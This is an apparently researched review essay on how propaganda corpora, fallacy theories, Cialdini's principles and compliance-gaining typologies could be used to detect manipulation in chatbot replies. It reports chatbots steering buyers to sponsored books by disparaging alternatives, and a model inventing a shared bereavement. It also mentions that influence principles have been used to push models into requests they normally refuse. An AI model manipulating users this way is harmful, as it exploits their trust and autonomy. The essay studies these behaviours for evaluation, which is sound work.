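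These scores don't prove that GPT-5 fails to understand loaded language. A trained model learns the annotators' habits, including how readily they mark a word, while a prompted model has only the definitions. Some of the errors counted here may be reasonable disagreements, like those the annotators had with each other. Training in one language can also fail to carry over to another. After Kmainasi and colleagues trained the Qwen model on English alone, its score for naming Arabic techniques fell from 0.238 to 0.047. This may be because propaganda is much rarer in the English data, so the model learned to leave most passages unmarked.

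More data has not solved the problem of rare techniques. In English, 11 techniques occurred fewer than 20 times in the test set, and the trained Qwen model scored zero on ten of them. It also scored zero on causal oversimplification, which occurred 40 times. Even on loaded language, the most common technique, it scored only 0.440. Newer language models may well do better than GPT-5, which dates from 2025, but it is still worth checking how much of a detector's overall score comes from loaded language and name calling.

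### What an annotation has room for

In the 2020 contest data, each annotation records the article's number, the technique, and the positions where the span starts and ends. That is enough for a newspaper article, but the format has no field for what a chatbot's user has just written or who she is. "You could always ask your sister for the money" is practical advice to one person but may be cruel pressure on someone who has just explained why she and her sister no longer speak.

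The labels also do not record timing. The repetition label comes closest because it connects several places in one text, but it cannot show that a chatbot repeated a suggestion after the user had refused it three times.

Annotators can miss a lot without context. In the meme study by Dimitrov and colleagues, annotators found smears in 263 of 950 memes when they saw only the captions, and in 602 when they could also see the pictures. None of these projects tested whether annotators label a chatbot's reply differently when they can also read the conversation before it.

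The focus on techniques that occur in journalism also shaped the list. Neither the 18 labels nor the 23 include an appeal to guilt, one of the eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues looked for in chatbot replies. That is unsurprising, since journalists seldom know what an individual reader might feel guilty about. The 2023 scheme has an "appeal to time", though, which seems to be the label closest to false urgency.

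Researchers could fill some of these gaps by annotating transcripts and recording the turn number and the user's last message. The small steps that worry El-Sayed and colleagues would still be hard to annotate. Over twenty replies, a chatbot might lead someone from taking a little less of a prescribed medicine to stopping it altogether, with each reply going only slightly further than the last. An annotator could read all twenty without finding a span to mark.

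## Fallacy lists and when a listed argument is reasonable

Logic textbooks also list several of the labels in the news corpora, such as straw man, red herring and appeal to authority, as fallacies. The most common definition of a fallacy is an argument that seems valid but is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers usually divide fallacies into formal and informal ones. A formal fallacy has a faulty logical structure. An example is "If it rained, the ground is wet; the ground is wet; so it rained," which fails because a sprinkler could also have wet the ground.

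An informal fallacy is an argument that fails because of its content, its wording or how someone uses it. Textbooks include appeals to authority, popularity and fear in this group. People who study manipulation also worry about these appeals, but each is sometimes a good argument.

### A list without a theory

Hamblin (1970), in *Fallacies*, gave the name "standard treatment" to the account of fallacies repeated in introductory textbooks, which he thought debased and dogmatic. The textbooks handed down names and stock examples without a theory of what made the listed arguments wrong. A little over fifty years later, Hitchcock, in *Textbook treatments of fallacies*, examined six textbooks that had gone into ten or more editions to see whether they had improved, and answered "not much".

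Hamblin's history was not entirely fair. *Two-Tier Fallacy Theory* (Hinton and Wagemans, 2025) cites later research showing that earlier writers approached fallacies in many different ways, and that many did not focus on logical validity. This variety helps explain why the list is such a jumble. It mixes faulty structures and ambiguous sentences with bad moves in a conversation, and unlike Miller's seven devices, it had no single compiler. The names have also changed meaning. John Locke did not use *ad hominem* to mean a personal attack, and his *ad verecundiam*, now the Latin name for an appeal to authority, was not an argument from expert opinion.

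### Walton's questions for an expert

The philosopher Douglas Walton started from arguments that people are right to use. Everyday reasoning relies on patterns that support a conclusion without proving it, which he called argumentation schemes. In the scheme for expert opinion, someone is an expert in a subject and asserts something within it, which gives a listener a reason to accept it. Walton treated many fallacies as misuses of such schemes. He proposed six critical questions for testing an appeal to an expert:

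1. Expertise: how credible is this person as an expert?
2. Field: does her expertise cover the subject of the claim?
3. Opinion: what exactly did she say, and does it imply the claim?
4. Trustworthiness: is she personally reliable?
5. Consistency: does the claim fit with what other experts say?
6. Backup evidence: does she have evidence for what she said?

Once a listener asks one of these questions, the speaker has to answer it satisfactorily or the appeal loses its weight. Professor Hale, for example, opposed the bus scheme in the invented newspaper passage above. A sceptical reader would probably ask what she is a professor of, but might forget to ask what she said. If she said only that two of the routes are too slow, her opinion does not imply that the scheme will wreck the high street.

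Wagemans (2011), in *The assessment of argumentation from expert opinion*, calls Walton's suggestions useful but "fairly unsystematic". Analysts must also first decide which scheme an argument belongs to, and Hinton and Wagemans complain that the 400-page book on schemes by Walton and his co-authors never explains how, although it lists 11 subtypes of the appeal to popular opinion alone. They think analysts are therefore likely to choose a scheme based on where they already suspect a fault. An annotator who distrusts a speaker could choose from any list of techniques in the same way.

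### Breaking the rules of a discussion

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed pragma-dialectics, an approach that defines a fallacy as any breach of the rules of a critical discussion. This is their term for an ideal discussion in which people try to resolve a disagreement by agreeing on whether a claim is acceptable. One rule is that speakers must justify their claims when challenged. Breaking a rule is a fallacy because it can make the disagreement harder to resolve.

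On this account, the fault in "Professor Hale opposes it, and that settles the matter" is the second half, where the speaker tries to end the discussion before anyone has questioned Hale. The approach also works for faults that show only over several turns. A chatbot that changes the subject whenever a user asks for its source is failing to defend its claim, even if each reply looks harmless on its own.

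Walton thought that what counts as a fallacy depends on the goal of the conversation. Hinton and Wagemans explain that he would call evading the burden of proof a fallacy in a scientific discussion but might accept it in some legal settings. In pragma-dialectics, evading the burden of proof is always a fallacy.

Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015), in *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious*, object that few real arguments come close to the ideal of a critical discussion. Candidates in a televised presidential debate, for example, are trying to win votes, and nobody expects them to agree. An analyst who applied the rules of a critical discussion to the debate would have to call most of what they said fallacious, even if it was reasonable for people seeking election. But if the analyst exempts debates, the theory can't help assess some of the most familiar arguments in public life.

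They also point out that people can reason badly alone. Someone who takes a homeopathic pill, recovers from a cold three days later and credits the pill has not broken a rule of conversation. Pragma-dialectics covers such cases with a rule that arguers must apply appropriate patterns of inference correctly, but the rule does not define correct application.

### How much an expert's word is worth

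In *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, the psychologists Hahn and Oaksford (2006) use Bayes' theorem to assess how strong an argument is. In their account, its strength depends on how likely the listener thought the claim was beforehand and how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

Suppose a listener gives a claim a probability of 0.30 and then learns that an expert asserts it. This expert would assert the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The probability that the claim is true and the expert asserts it is 0.30 × 0.80, or 0.24. The probability that it is false and the expert asserts it anyway is 0.70 × 0.20, or 0.14. The listener's new probability is the first figure divided by the sum of both:

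0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

If a company instead pays the expert to assert the claim, and he does so 80% of the time whether or not it is true, the probability becomes 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.56), or 0.30, which is where the listener started. A speaker could report both experts in the same words, "a leading expert says this works", but the report would be good evidence only if the expert was not paid to say it.

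| Probability beforehand | Expert asserts it if true | Expert asserts it if false | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 80% | 20% | 0.63 |
| 0.30 | 80% | 80% | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 20% | 2% | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 80% | 20% | 0.04 |

The third expert seldom asserts the claim, but she is the best witness when she does, because she almost never asserts it when it is false. In the last row, a good expert barely makes a very unlikely claim believable. Walton's questions fit this account well, since most of them help us find out how far apart the two percentages are.

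The philosopher Mizrahi argues that appeals to expert opinion are weak, because studies of expert performance suggest that an expert's judgement does not make a claim significantly more likely to be true. Boudry and colleagues think deferring to experts is often rational, and warn that dismissing it would undermine "the whole social fabric of knowledge". Experts are surely more reliable in some fields than in others, so a listener also has to find out how reliable they are in the field in question.

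People seem to make rough adjustments of this kind. *The Appeal to Expert Opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments in which participants rated how convincing a claim was when an expert supported it, and the ratings broadly matched a Bayesian model. But listeners can only adjust correctly if they know what sort of speaker they are hearing. The participants in Akbulut and colleagues' policy chats did not know that Gemini had been told what to argue. Its assertions were no stronger as evidence than the paid expert's. A participant who took it for the first expert in the table would move from 0.30 to 0.63 on an assertion that should not have moved her at all. She could still learn from the reasons Gemini gave, if she checked them. She could make this mistake without any guilt appeal or false deadline, so a judge looking for those cues could miss it.

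Hahn and Oaksford claim some success in explaining fallacies but do not present Bayesian probability as a complete theory of argument strength. The probabilities in their account are personal degrees of belief, so two annotators with different starting beliefs could both follow Bayes' theorem and still disagree about whether an argument is good.

### Popularity and fear

The strength of an appeal to popularity depends heavily on whether people made up their minds separately. Suppose ten people assert the claim above, and each would do so 60% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. If all ten reached their opinion independently, their agreement raises the claim's probability from 0.30 to about 0.96. If nine of them copied the tenth, "everyone agrees" is still accurate, but the probability rises only to about 0.39, because there is only one independent opinion.

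The label *ad populum* doesn't distinguish reasonable appeals to popular opinion from fallacious ones. Boudry and colleagues note that climate-change deniers use the label against anyone who mentions the consensus of expert panels such as the IPCC, the UN's climate science body.

An appeal to fear usually concerns what to do, so the size of the danger matters as well as its probability. Hahn and Oaksford use decision theory to assess slippery slope arguments in the same way. They compare the warning that legalising cannabis will increase heroin use with the warning that it will make more people listen to reggae. Even if both outcomes were equally likely, the heroin warning would be a far stronger argument, because people care much more about heroin use. A third warning, that banning private automatic weapons would be a first step towards a communist state, is weak because the outcome is so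 improbable.

By the same test, it can be reasonable to act on a fear that is probably mistaken. Boudry and colleagues imagine someone who feels sick a few hours after eating a mushroom. The evidence against the mushroom is slight, but avoiding that kind in future is easy, and eating a poisonous one could be disastrous. The calculation changes when the precaution is expensive. A 1% chance of losing £10,000 is an average loss of £100, which might justify spending £20 on protection but hardly £500. A seller could still use an accurate account of the danger to frighten a customer into paying the £500.

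### The Fallacy Fork

Boudry and colleagues conclude from cases like these that the whole idea of a list of fallacies is a mistake. They argue this with a dilemma called the Fallacy Fork. A strict definition of a fallacy picks out clearly bad arguments that hardly anyone makes. A definition loose enough to fit what people really say also includes reasonable arguments, so the label no longer distinguishes them from bad ones.

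They apply this to the *ad hominem* argument, which attacks the person making a claim. On a strict definition, the fallacy is to argue that a man's case against climate change must be rubbish because he belongs to a free-market think tank. Few people would say that, but many would say his membership is a reason to read his case with care, and they would be right. Similarly, a court lets a lawyer point out that a witness shares an interest with the defendant, although this too attacks the person.

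Real arguments are also often less explicit than textbook ones. If a speaker in a debate about a drug mentions that her opponent is on a manufacturer's payroll, she may be implying that his evidence is worthless, or only that the audience should be careful with it. If accused of a fallacy, she can say she was just stating a fact.

Boudry and colleagues claim that strict fallacies are rare, and they support this with well-chosen examples rather than counts. The news corpus of Da San Martino and colleagues allows a rough check, because its label for appeals to authority has a strict definition and the annotators still used it 169 times. The labels alone don't show whether strict fallacies are more common than Boudry and colleagues believe or whether the annotators also marked ordinary citations of experts, as one would expect from the Fork.

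In *Why Fallacies Don't Exist (except in textbooks)*, Boudry (2026) writes that he used to believe people could protect themselves by memorising the classic fallacies. He now calls himself a "fallacy apostate", at least partly because of his experience as a teacher. Downes, who has also taught fallacies, quotes Boudry's complaint that his students "hurled labels and considered the job done", and that most of the fallacies they found did not hold up when examined more closely.

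### A name as the start of a question

The best reply is Aikin's *A Modest Defense of Fallacy Theory* (2016). He concedes that very few real arguments match the textbook forms, but denies that this makes the names useless. He compares them to "negligence", which also covers many different acts and has unclear boundaries, but which people still need as a word for failing to take the care they could and should have taken. Aikin thinks a charge of fallacy should work as a challenge. Once someone has plausibly made it, those who offered or accepted the argument have to defend it, perhaps by producing a missing piece of evidence, and the challenge succeeds if they have no answer.

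Boudry and colleagues similarly recommend responding to a suspected *ad hominem* by asking why the person's character matters to the claim. But they think the word "fallacy" mainly serves to frighten opponents into submission, while Aikin thinks people argue more self-consciously when they have names for common mistakes.

Aikin offers no trial showing that students use the names as he hopes, and his own classroom story suggests otherwise. After going home for Thanksgiving, students who had taken a survey of informal logic reported that all they could do was call "ad hominem" on uncles who talked politics. He blames courses that teach only fallacies, and wants teachers to cover how to repair arguments as well. Downes also kept teaching fallacies but changed his method. He tells students that recognising the signs of a fallacy is only the first of three steps, because the signs are often misleading.

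### What a judge can mark without checking

An LLM judge that reads a reply and marks "appeal to authority" has taken the first of Downes's steps. Hinton and Wagemans propose keeping this step separate from any verdict. An analyst first identifies the type of argument in purely descriptive terms. For example, "The economy has grown, because the Prime Minister said so" supports a statement by pointing to who made it, which anyone can see from the words. The analyst then assesses the argument's reasoning, its language and the process in which someone put it forward. Only this second stage can show that the argument is a fallacy, and it should also show what went wrong.

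The cues that Akbulut and colleagues counted do not separate identifying a kind of argument from judging it. "Appeal to fear" is a neutral description, while "false urgency" is an accusation, so a propensity score that counts both mixes descriptions with judgments.

Developers could borrow the two stages without the rest of the theory by having the judge first name the type of appeal, then answer questions like Walton's, with "cannot tell" allowed as an answer. A judge with a search engine could often check a professor's field or whether a sale ends tonight, but it would have much more trouble establishing whether a user's mother will be hurt if he stays at home.

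Without the second stage, a count of cues can overstate or understate the amount of bad argument in a model's replies, because it includes reasonable warnings and misses innuendo that doesn't take a listed form. A comparison between two versions of a model may still be valid if both make reasonable appeals equally often, but evaluators would have to check that they do.

Counting listed fallacies in a model's replies becomes riskier when developers train the model to lower the count. Suppose a user writes that the carbon monoxide alarm is sounding and everyone in the house has a headache. A good reply would tell them to get out immediately because the gas can kill them. A judge that checks only the form of an argument could flag this reply for both fear and urgency, and give a better score to one that calmly suggested changing the alarm's battery.

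## Cialdini's principles of influence

Propaganda analysts and logicians compiled their lists to expose bad persuasion, but the American social psychologist Robert Cialdini wanted to know why persuasion works. His book *Influence* (1984) is about why people agree to requests, including ones they later regret accepting.

Cialdini started with laboratory experiments but concluded that they could not show him which techniques mattered outside the university. So for nearly three years he also spent time among people who persuade for a living. He answered newspaper advertisements for sales trainees, learned how companies taught staff to sell encyclopaedias and vacuum cleaners, and studied fundraisers and advertisers in much the same way. He came across thousands of tactics but thought that most relied on one of six principles. He added a seventh, unity, in *Pre-Suasion* (2016), and the 2021 edition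 of *Influence* includes it.

Cialdini trusted the professionals because a salesman who cannot get people to agree soon has to find other work, so the methods that last in a trade probably succeed. The argument is plausible, although a good salesman can also keep a useless habit. Cialdini's list had a sounder basis than Miller's seven devices because he could compare what he saw with experiments. But his choice of trades also shaped the list. Someone selling vacuum cleaners has perhaps an hour to get a single decision from a stranger, while a doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking may have ten years.

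### What the seven principles are

Cialdini argues that people rely on simple rules because they meet more information than they can weigh. These rules usually serve them well, but a persuader who supplies the right cue can trigger one even when the cue is misleading. Cialdini compares this to mother turkeys, which look after their chicks largely because the chicks cheep. In an experiment he describes, a turkey mothered a stuffed polecat, normally an enemy, for as long as the polecat played a recording of cheeping.

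| Principle | What the persuader does | Why people respond |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Gives something first, or makes a concession | People feel obliged to repay what they receive, even if they never asked for it |
| Commitment and consistency | Gets a small promise or statement, then asks for something that fits it | People want to be consistent and to look consistent, above all after a free and public commitment |
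| Social proof | Points to others who have already agreed | People who are unsure treat what others do as evidence of what is right |
| Liking | Is friendly, pays compliments or finds things in common | People prefer to say yes to someone they like |
| Authority | Cites an expert, or displays a title or uniform | Deferring to experts saves effort and is usually wise |
| Scarcity | Says that time or supplies are running out | People take rarity as a sign of quality and dislike losing the chance to choose |
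| Unity | Appeals to a shared identity, such as a family, nation or faith | People favour those they think of as "us" |

Cialdini's principles of authority and liking roughly correspond to the testimonial and plain folks devices that Miller described in 1937. Miller described what a propagandist does, while Cialdini also offers a reason why it should work, which experimenters can test.

### Asking more than once

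Some of the best-known tests involve request sequences, in which the persuader uses one request or agreement to prepare the way for another.

The foot-in-the-door technique starts with a request so small that most people grant it, then follows with a larger one. In an experiment Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported in 1966, a researcher asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly sign reading "Drive Carefully" on their front lawns. Only 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had accepted a three-inch sign about safe driving two weeks before. The usual explanation is that people who grant the small request come to see themselves as public-spirited and act accordingly. Nearly half of those who had only signed a petition about keeping California beautiful also accepted the large sign, which fits this explanation because the petition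 had nothing to do with driving.

The door-in-the-face technique instead starts with a large request and follows it with a smaller one. In 1975, Cialdini and his colleagues reported that no students agreed to spend two hours a week for at least two years counselling young offenders. When the researchers then asked the same students to take a group of young offenders on a single trip to the zoo, 50% agreed, compared with 17% of students who heard only the zoo request.

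Cialdini argues that the smaller request looks like a concession, so the student feels obliged to make one in return. The researchers also tested whether contrast alone could explain the result, since a zoo trip sounds easy after a two-year commitment. When they only described the larger commitment before asking about the zoo, just 25% agreed. In a second experiment, the advantage disappeared when the smaller request came from a different person, who had made no concession for the student to return.

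Low-balling means getting someone to agree to a request before revealing its drawbacks. A car dealer might quote a good price, wait until the customer has decided to buy, and then claim to have found an error and raise the price. In 1978, Cialdini and his colleagues tested a milder version by inviting students to take part in a study. When they mentioned at the outset that it began at 7 a.m., 31% agreed. When they mentioned the time only after a student had said yes, 56% still agreed to come.

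Later results show smaller effects. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, have usually put the average effect of the foot-in-the-door and door-in-the-face techniques at a correlation of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. A correlation of 0.1 could mean, for example, that 55% of people agree after the sequence of requests and 45% agree without it. The figures from the zoo experiment work out to a correlation of about 0.35. The door-in-the-face technique seems to work best when the same person makes both requests with little delay and the request is for a good cause, although Cialdini also saw the principle behind it at work among salesmen.

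A chatbot could use the foot-in-the-door technique by persuading someone to accept a free trial, then asking them three days later to pay for a year. A reader would need to see both messages to recognize the technique.

### Overlaps and omissions

An experiment Dennis Regan published in 1971 gives some reason to treat reciprocity and liking as separate principles. In some sessions, an assistant posing as another participant returned from a break with a Coke for the real participant. He later asked the participant to buy raffle tickets. People who had received a Coke bought about twice as many tickets as those who hadn't, and how much they liked him made little difference to how many they bought.

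Other boundaries between the principles are harder to draw. *Mind What You Ask For* (Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2025) defines social proof to include agreement by "widely admired and well-known individuals", who could as easily count as authorities or as people we like. It also mentions resemblance and shared beliefs under liking, which leaves little to distinguish liking from unity.

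Cialdini deliberately left self-interest out of his principles because he took it for granted that people want to get as much as possible for as little as possible. He also left out giving good reasons, because his subject was what people do when they are not weighing reasons.

These omissions matter more for chatbots than for salespeople. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated everyday conversations with five models and labelled the replies using a different list of 40 techniques. The two most common were logical appeal, in 68.9% of replies, and framing, in 34.3%. Neither is one of Cialdini's principles. Cialdini also has no separate principle for appeals to guilt or fear, which Akbulut and colleagues counted.

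Cialdini's list is incomplete even for chatbots that are selling something. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), participants chose an e-book to receive, and some chatbots were instructed to steer them towards "sponsored" titles, which the researchers had picked at random. With these chatbots, 61.2% of participants chose a sponsored book, compared with 22.4% of those using an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top.

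Salvi and colleagues read the transcripts and drew up their own list of 11 strategies. The two that best predicted that a customer would choose a sponsored book were adding caveats to the other books and describing them in a perfunctory way. The models chose when to use each strategy, so this is a correlation, and some customers may have been easier to steer. Salvi and colleagues point out that existing frameworks do not cover such disparagement. Miller might have called it card stacking, since the chatbot tilts the comparison by playing down the alternatives.

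### True and invented scarcity

A principle of influence describes why people agree, not whether they should. A customer deciding whether to book tonight would want to know that a theatre has only two seats left. Saying so when it has two hundred is a lie, and some consumer laws ban such lies outright. Cialdini originally called the principles "weapons of influence", but the 2021 edition uses the more neutral "levers".

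Cialdini's ethical test follows from his view that mental shortcuts serve people well only if the cues are reliable. A persuader may therefore point to a principle that really applies but may not fake one. An advertiser who truthfully says that a toothpaste is the best-selling brand gives shoppers useful evidence, and Cialdini regards that advertiser as an ally. A nightclub owner who keeps a queue outside a half-empty club is faking such evidence, and Cialdini thinks people should retaliate, for instance by taking their business elsewhere.

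The test is easy to apply to chatbots. A model that tells a grieving user "I lost my mother too" fails because it invented the shared experience. But this is mainly a test of honesty, and under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, an honest persuader can still manipulate by exploiting a bias. The students who agreed to a study before learning that it began at 7 a.m. had heard nothing false. Arguably, the researchers misled them by leaving out the time, but then the test needs a rule about which omissions count. A chatbot could also remind an anxious customer of a real deadline every five minutes without saying anything false.

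Teaching a language model about persuasive strategies can make it worse at telling true claims from false ones if it isn't reminded that the strategies are neutral. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave two models descriptions of 13 groups of persuasive strategies, including six of Cialdini's seven principles. The models then answered as simulated American adults and rated how believable true and false claims were, from 1 to 7. On claims it reported knowing nothing about, Gemini 2.5 Flash normally rated true ones 0.88 points above false ones. After reading about the strategies, it rated true claims lower, and the gap fell to 0.44. When the researchers added a reminder that a persuasive strategy does not make a claim false, the gap rose to 1.96.

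The other model, GPT-4o-mini, improved even without the reminder. Learning the strategies did not make people more suspicious either. In an experiment with 749 American adults, belief in true claims was almost identical whichever instructions they had read, although learning the strategies did not significantly improve their overall judgement. The problem may therefore be limited to some models, but adding a one-sentence reminder to a judge's instructions is an easy precaution.

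### Counting the principles in AI text

Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues asked 12 models from four developers to argue about controversial issues such as abortion and the death penalty. Four researchers then read 517 of the replies and counted a principle as present if at least three of them had marked it. The researchers did not report how often they agreed. Requiring three votes excludes stray labels, but it also lowers the count for principles that are hard to recognise.

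*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) looked at advice instead of argument. A simulated lifelong member of one religion told 20 models about feeling drawn to another. Human raters read 28 of the replies and highlighted the passages that most affected how encouraging they found them, and one of the researchers labelled the influence principles used. The sample contained four replies from each of seven levels of encouragement, so it over-represents strong responses. It shows which principles can appear but is a poor guide to their frequency.

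The table compares both studies with the 214,646 fact-checked claims from which Guo and colleagues derived their strategies. Those claims date from 2019 to April 2024 and are in 51 languages.

| Principle | AI arguments on controversial issues | AI advice on changing religion | Fact-checked claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social proof | 59% | 9 of 28 | 20.9% |
| Authority | 45.6% | 17 of 28 | about 65% |
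| Commitment and consistency | 41.8% | 23 of 28 | 26.6% |
| Liking | 27.1% | 7 of 28 | 5–7% |
| Scarcity | 8.3% | 0 | 5–7% |
| Reciprocity | 1.9% | 0 | not among the strategies |
| Unity | not counted | 0 | 5–7% |

Reciprocity comes last or is missing in all three columns. The 1.9% amounts to about ten replies. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports a similar pattern when models tried to persuade other models about public policy. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 relied most on commitment and social proof, and made little use of reciprocity or scarcity. Researchers have also used the principles on language models, for example to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

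How often models use the other principles depends heavily on the prompt. When Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues told models to use rational arguments, most of them relied on authority and social proof. With emotional prompts, the models made more use of commitment, liking, social proof and scarcity. The percentages in the first column therefore partly reflect how many replies to each kind of prompt the researchers read.

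The labels in the religion study also cover some ordinary advice. Israelsen and colleagues counted suggestions to read scripture or attend a service as appeals to commitment, because small steps can increase someone's investment in a new faith. The foot-in-the-door experiments suggest how this might happen, but a sensible friend would also recommend attending a service before converting. The clearest appeal to consistency came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which told a Hindu user that becoming Bahá'í would be "a harmonious spiritual evolution, not a rejection of your past". Israelsen and colleagues describe the evidence as light to moderate, and they did not measure whether such sentences change anyone's mind.

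### Do models avoid the hard sell?

The tasks explain much of the shortage of scarcity and reciprocity in these counts, so the counts don't show that developers have trained models to avoid pressure selling. Scarcity depends on a limited supply or a deadline, and opinions about the death penalty or religion usually have neither. Reciprocity needs a favour as well as a request, and a single reply has little room for both. The fact-checked claims have the same gaps, and many of them predate ChatGPT, so the shortage is not peculiar to machines. Cialdini took his principles from people who met their customers and had something to sell, and some of the principles don't transfer well to written opinions.

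The result for unity is harder to explain, since a conversation about leaving a religion seems a natural place for it. One explanation is that a model cannot honestly say "we Catholics", and another is that the labeller counted such appeals under other principles. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned a Jewish user that becoming a Jehovah's Witness would be "an enormous identity and community change". The labeller marked this reply as consistency, social proof and authority, but another reader might well have added unity.

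Reciprocity may also operate without leaving any words to label. *PersuasiveToM* (2025), a test of how well models understand persuasive conversations, defines it as helping people or giving them gifts so that they feel obliged to return the favour. If a chatbot spends an hour improving someone's CV and then suggests a paid plan, the user may feel awkward about refusing, but the transcript will show only the suggestion and not the sense of obligation. None of the studies that counted principles examined whether people feel indebted to a machine.

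Poungpeth and colleagues used a different list and did find reciprocity. It was more common in Gemini 2.5 Flash than in the other models, and more common when the simulated users sounded hurt. However, the model that did the labelling was often wrong. Only 58.3% of its labels matched a label from either of two experts.

The same study provides the best evidence that models differ from people. Poungpeth and colleagues compared the models' replies with 372 Reddit comments on the same topics. People sometimes used time pressure, which was rare or absent in the models' replies, and only people made threats. Because the topics were the same, the task is less likely to explain why the models used so little pressure. However, Reddit commenters are not salesmen, and they were writing for other readers as well as for the person who asked.

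The bookselling chatbots are a useful test because they had something to sell. Salvi and colleagues' final categories did not include scarcity or reciprocity, although they did include outright fabrication, which was rare. This suggests that the models seldom invented a shortage or offered a favour. But an e-book cannot run out, and the participants expected to get theirs free, so no discount could expire. A fairer test would give chatbots and human salespeople the same limited stock, such as concert tickets, and let them sell it over several messages.

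## Typologies of how people seek compliance

Cialdini studied people who persuade for a living. Other researchers asked how ordinary people get a friend, a child or a neighbour to do something, and called the subject compliance-gaining. A person complies by doing what someone else wants, whether or not they agree with it. A boy who does his homework because his father threatened to stop his pocket money has complied, even if he still thinks homework is pointless.

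### Marwell and Schmitt's 16 techniques

In *Compliance-Gaining Behavior* (1967), the sociologists Marwell and Schmitt set out to compile a preliminary list of the wide range of ways people try to get others to comply. They worked largely from theory, especially French and Raven's account of the sources of social power, which include expertise and control over rewards and punishments. In the invented examples below, a woman wants her brother to lend her his car.

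| Technique | What the persuader does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Promise / threat | Offers a reward for complying, or a punishment for refusing | "I'll fill the tank" / "Then I won't help you move house" |
| Positive / negative expertise | Points to good or bad results that will follow from "the nature of things" | "A long drive will charge the battery" / "It'll go flat if it just sits there" |
| Positive / negative self-feeling | Says how he will feel about himself | "You'll be glad you helped" / "You'll feel awful if I miss this interview" |
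| Positive / negative altercasting | Says what kind of person would agree or refuse | "A generous brother would say yes" / "Only a selfish one would say no" |
| Positive / negative esteem | Says what people he values will think | "Mum will be so pleased" / "Mum will be ashamed of you" |
| Liking | Is friendly first, to put him in a good mood | She asks about his holiday |
| Pre-giving | Rewards him before asking | She brings him dinner |
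| Aversive stimulation | Punishes him until he complies | She sulks all weekend |
| Debt | Reminds him of past favours | "I drove you to work all through March" |
| Moral appeal | Says that refusing is immoral | "It's wrong to turn your back on family" |
| Altruism | Asks him to do it for her sake | "I really need this. Please, for me" |

Several of these techniques depend on what has already happened between the two people. A radio speaker could threaten his listeners, but he could hardly remind each of them that he once gave them a lift to work. The list also lacks entries for simply asking and for lying about why she needs the car.

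Marwell and Schmitt tested the list by giving 608 undergraduates four imaginary situations, each with 16 messages, and asking whether they would use each message. They then applied factor analysis, which looks for groups of answers that rise and fall together across respondents and treats each group as a sign of one underlying factor. They found five factors: rewarding activity, punishing activity, expertise, appeals to impersonal commitments, and appeals to personal commitments.

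### Five factors or one?

Boster (1977), in *An Empathy Model of Compliance-Gaining Message Selection*, argued that Marwell and Schmitt had misunderstood their factor analysis. The factors describe differences among respondents, so they cannot show which messages belong together. A survey of students can't settle whether a promise is a kind of reward, because that depends on what the words mean.

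He also thought that there was really only one factor. In his model, a persuader estimates how well the listener would take a message and rejects anything below a personal "ethical threshold". Since people are sometimes unsure how a message will sound, the model gives a probability:

probability of using the message = Φ(A − T)

A is how positively the persuader expects the listener to react, T is the persuader's threshold, and Φ is the cumulative distribution of the random error in A. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the persuader will use a message 84% of the time when A is one unit above T, half the time when A equals T, and 16% of the time when A is one unit below T.

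One factor can look like several. Suppose a third of people would use none of the messages, a third only the mild ones, and a third all of them. Answers to any two harsh messages would then have a correlation of 1, as would answers to any two mild ones. But answers to a harsh message and a mild one would have a correlation of only 0.5, because a third of people would use the mild one but not the harsh one. Factor analysis would probably report a "harsh" factor and a "mild" factor, although people differ only in how far they are willing to go.

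Boster reanalysed the original data and found that they fitted this model well. He also found that people accepted harsher messages when they believed they were acting for the other person's good. Developers might likewise tolerate guilt appeals from a chatbot that helps people stop smoking but not from one that sells shoes.

### Choosing a message or writing one

If Boster was right, the questionnaire mainly measured how willing students were to be unpleasant, or to admit that they were. Critics of such checklists argued that people tick the messages that sound most acceptable. A checklist also can't reveal a technique that isn't on it.

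The alternative is to collect messages that people write themselves and derive the categories from them. Wiseman and Schenck-Hamlin (1981), in *A Multidimensional Scaling Validation of an Inductively-Derived Set of Compliance-Gaining Strategies*, claimed that a list made this way was more valid and reliable. Sorensen (1989), in *The strategy selection-construction controversy*, offered a scheme for coding messages written by teachers. People who write freely can use techniques that a preset list leaves out, but someone then has to label their messages, and the low agreement among the news annotators shows how difficult that can be.

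Both methods usually rely on imaginary situations. *Situational influences on the selection of compliance-gaining messages*, a 1985 paper, reports one study of that kind and another in which participants recalled a real attempt to persuade someone. The situation had only a few small effects on which messages people chose. Recalled conversations are more realistic than invented ones, but people may remember themselves as more polite than they were.

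Evaluators of AI systems can largely avoid this problem by studying what a model writes to people. Asking it which techniques it would use resembles handing it a checklist, and its answer may be a poor guide to its behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues instead counted the techniques in Gemini's messages to people.

### From 820 strategies to 64

Researchers kept producing new lists, and in 1994 Kathy Kellermann and Tim Cole tried to combine them in an article subtitled "Taxonomic disorder and strategic confusion". Changing Minds, a website about persuasion, reports that they found more than 820 strategies in the academic literature and reduced them to 64.

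Marwell and Schmitt's list already has some of this disorder. Boster gives the example of a father who tells his son, "Your friends would be proud of you if you did well in math." The remark counts as positive esteem because it mentions the friends' opinion, but it could also count as positive expertise because their pride is a good result of doing the work.

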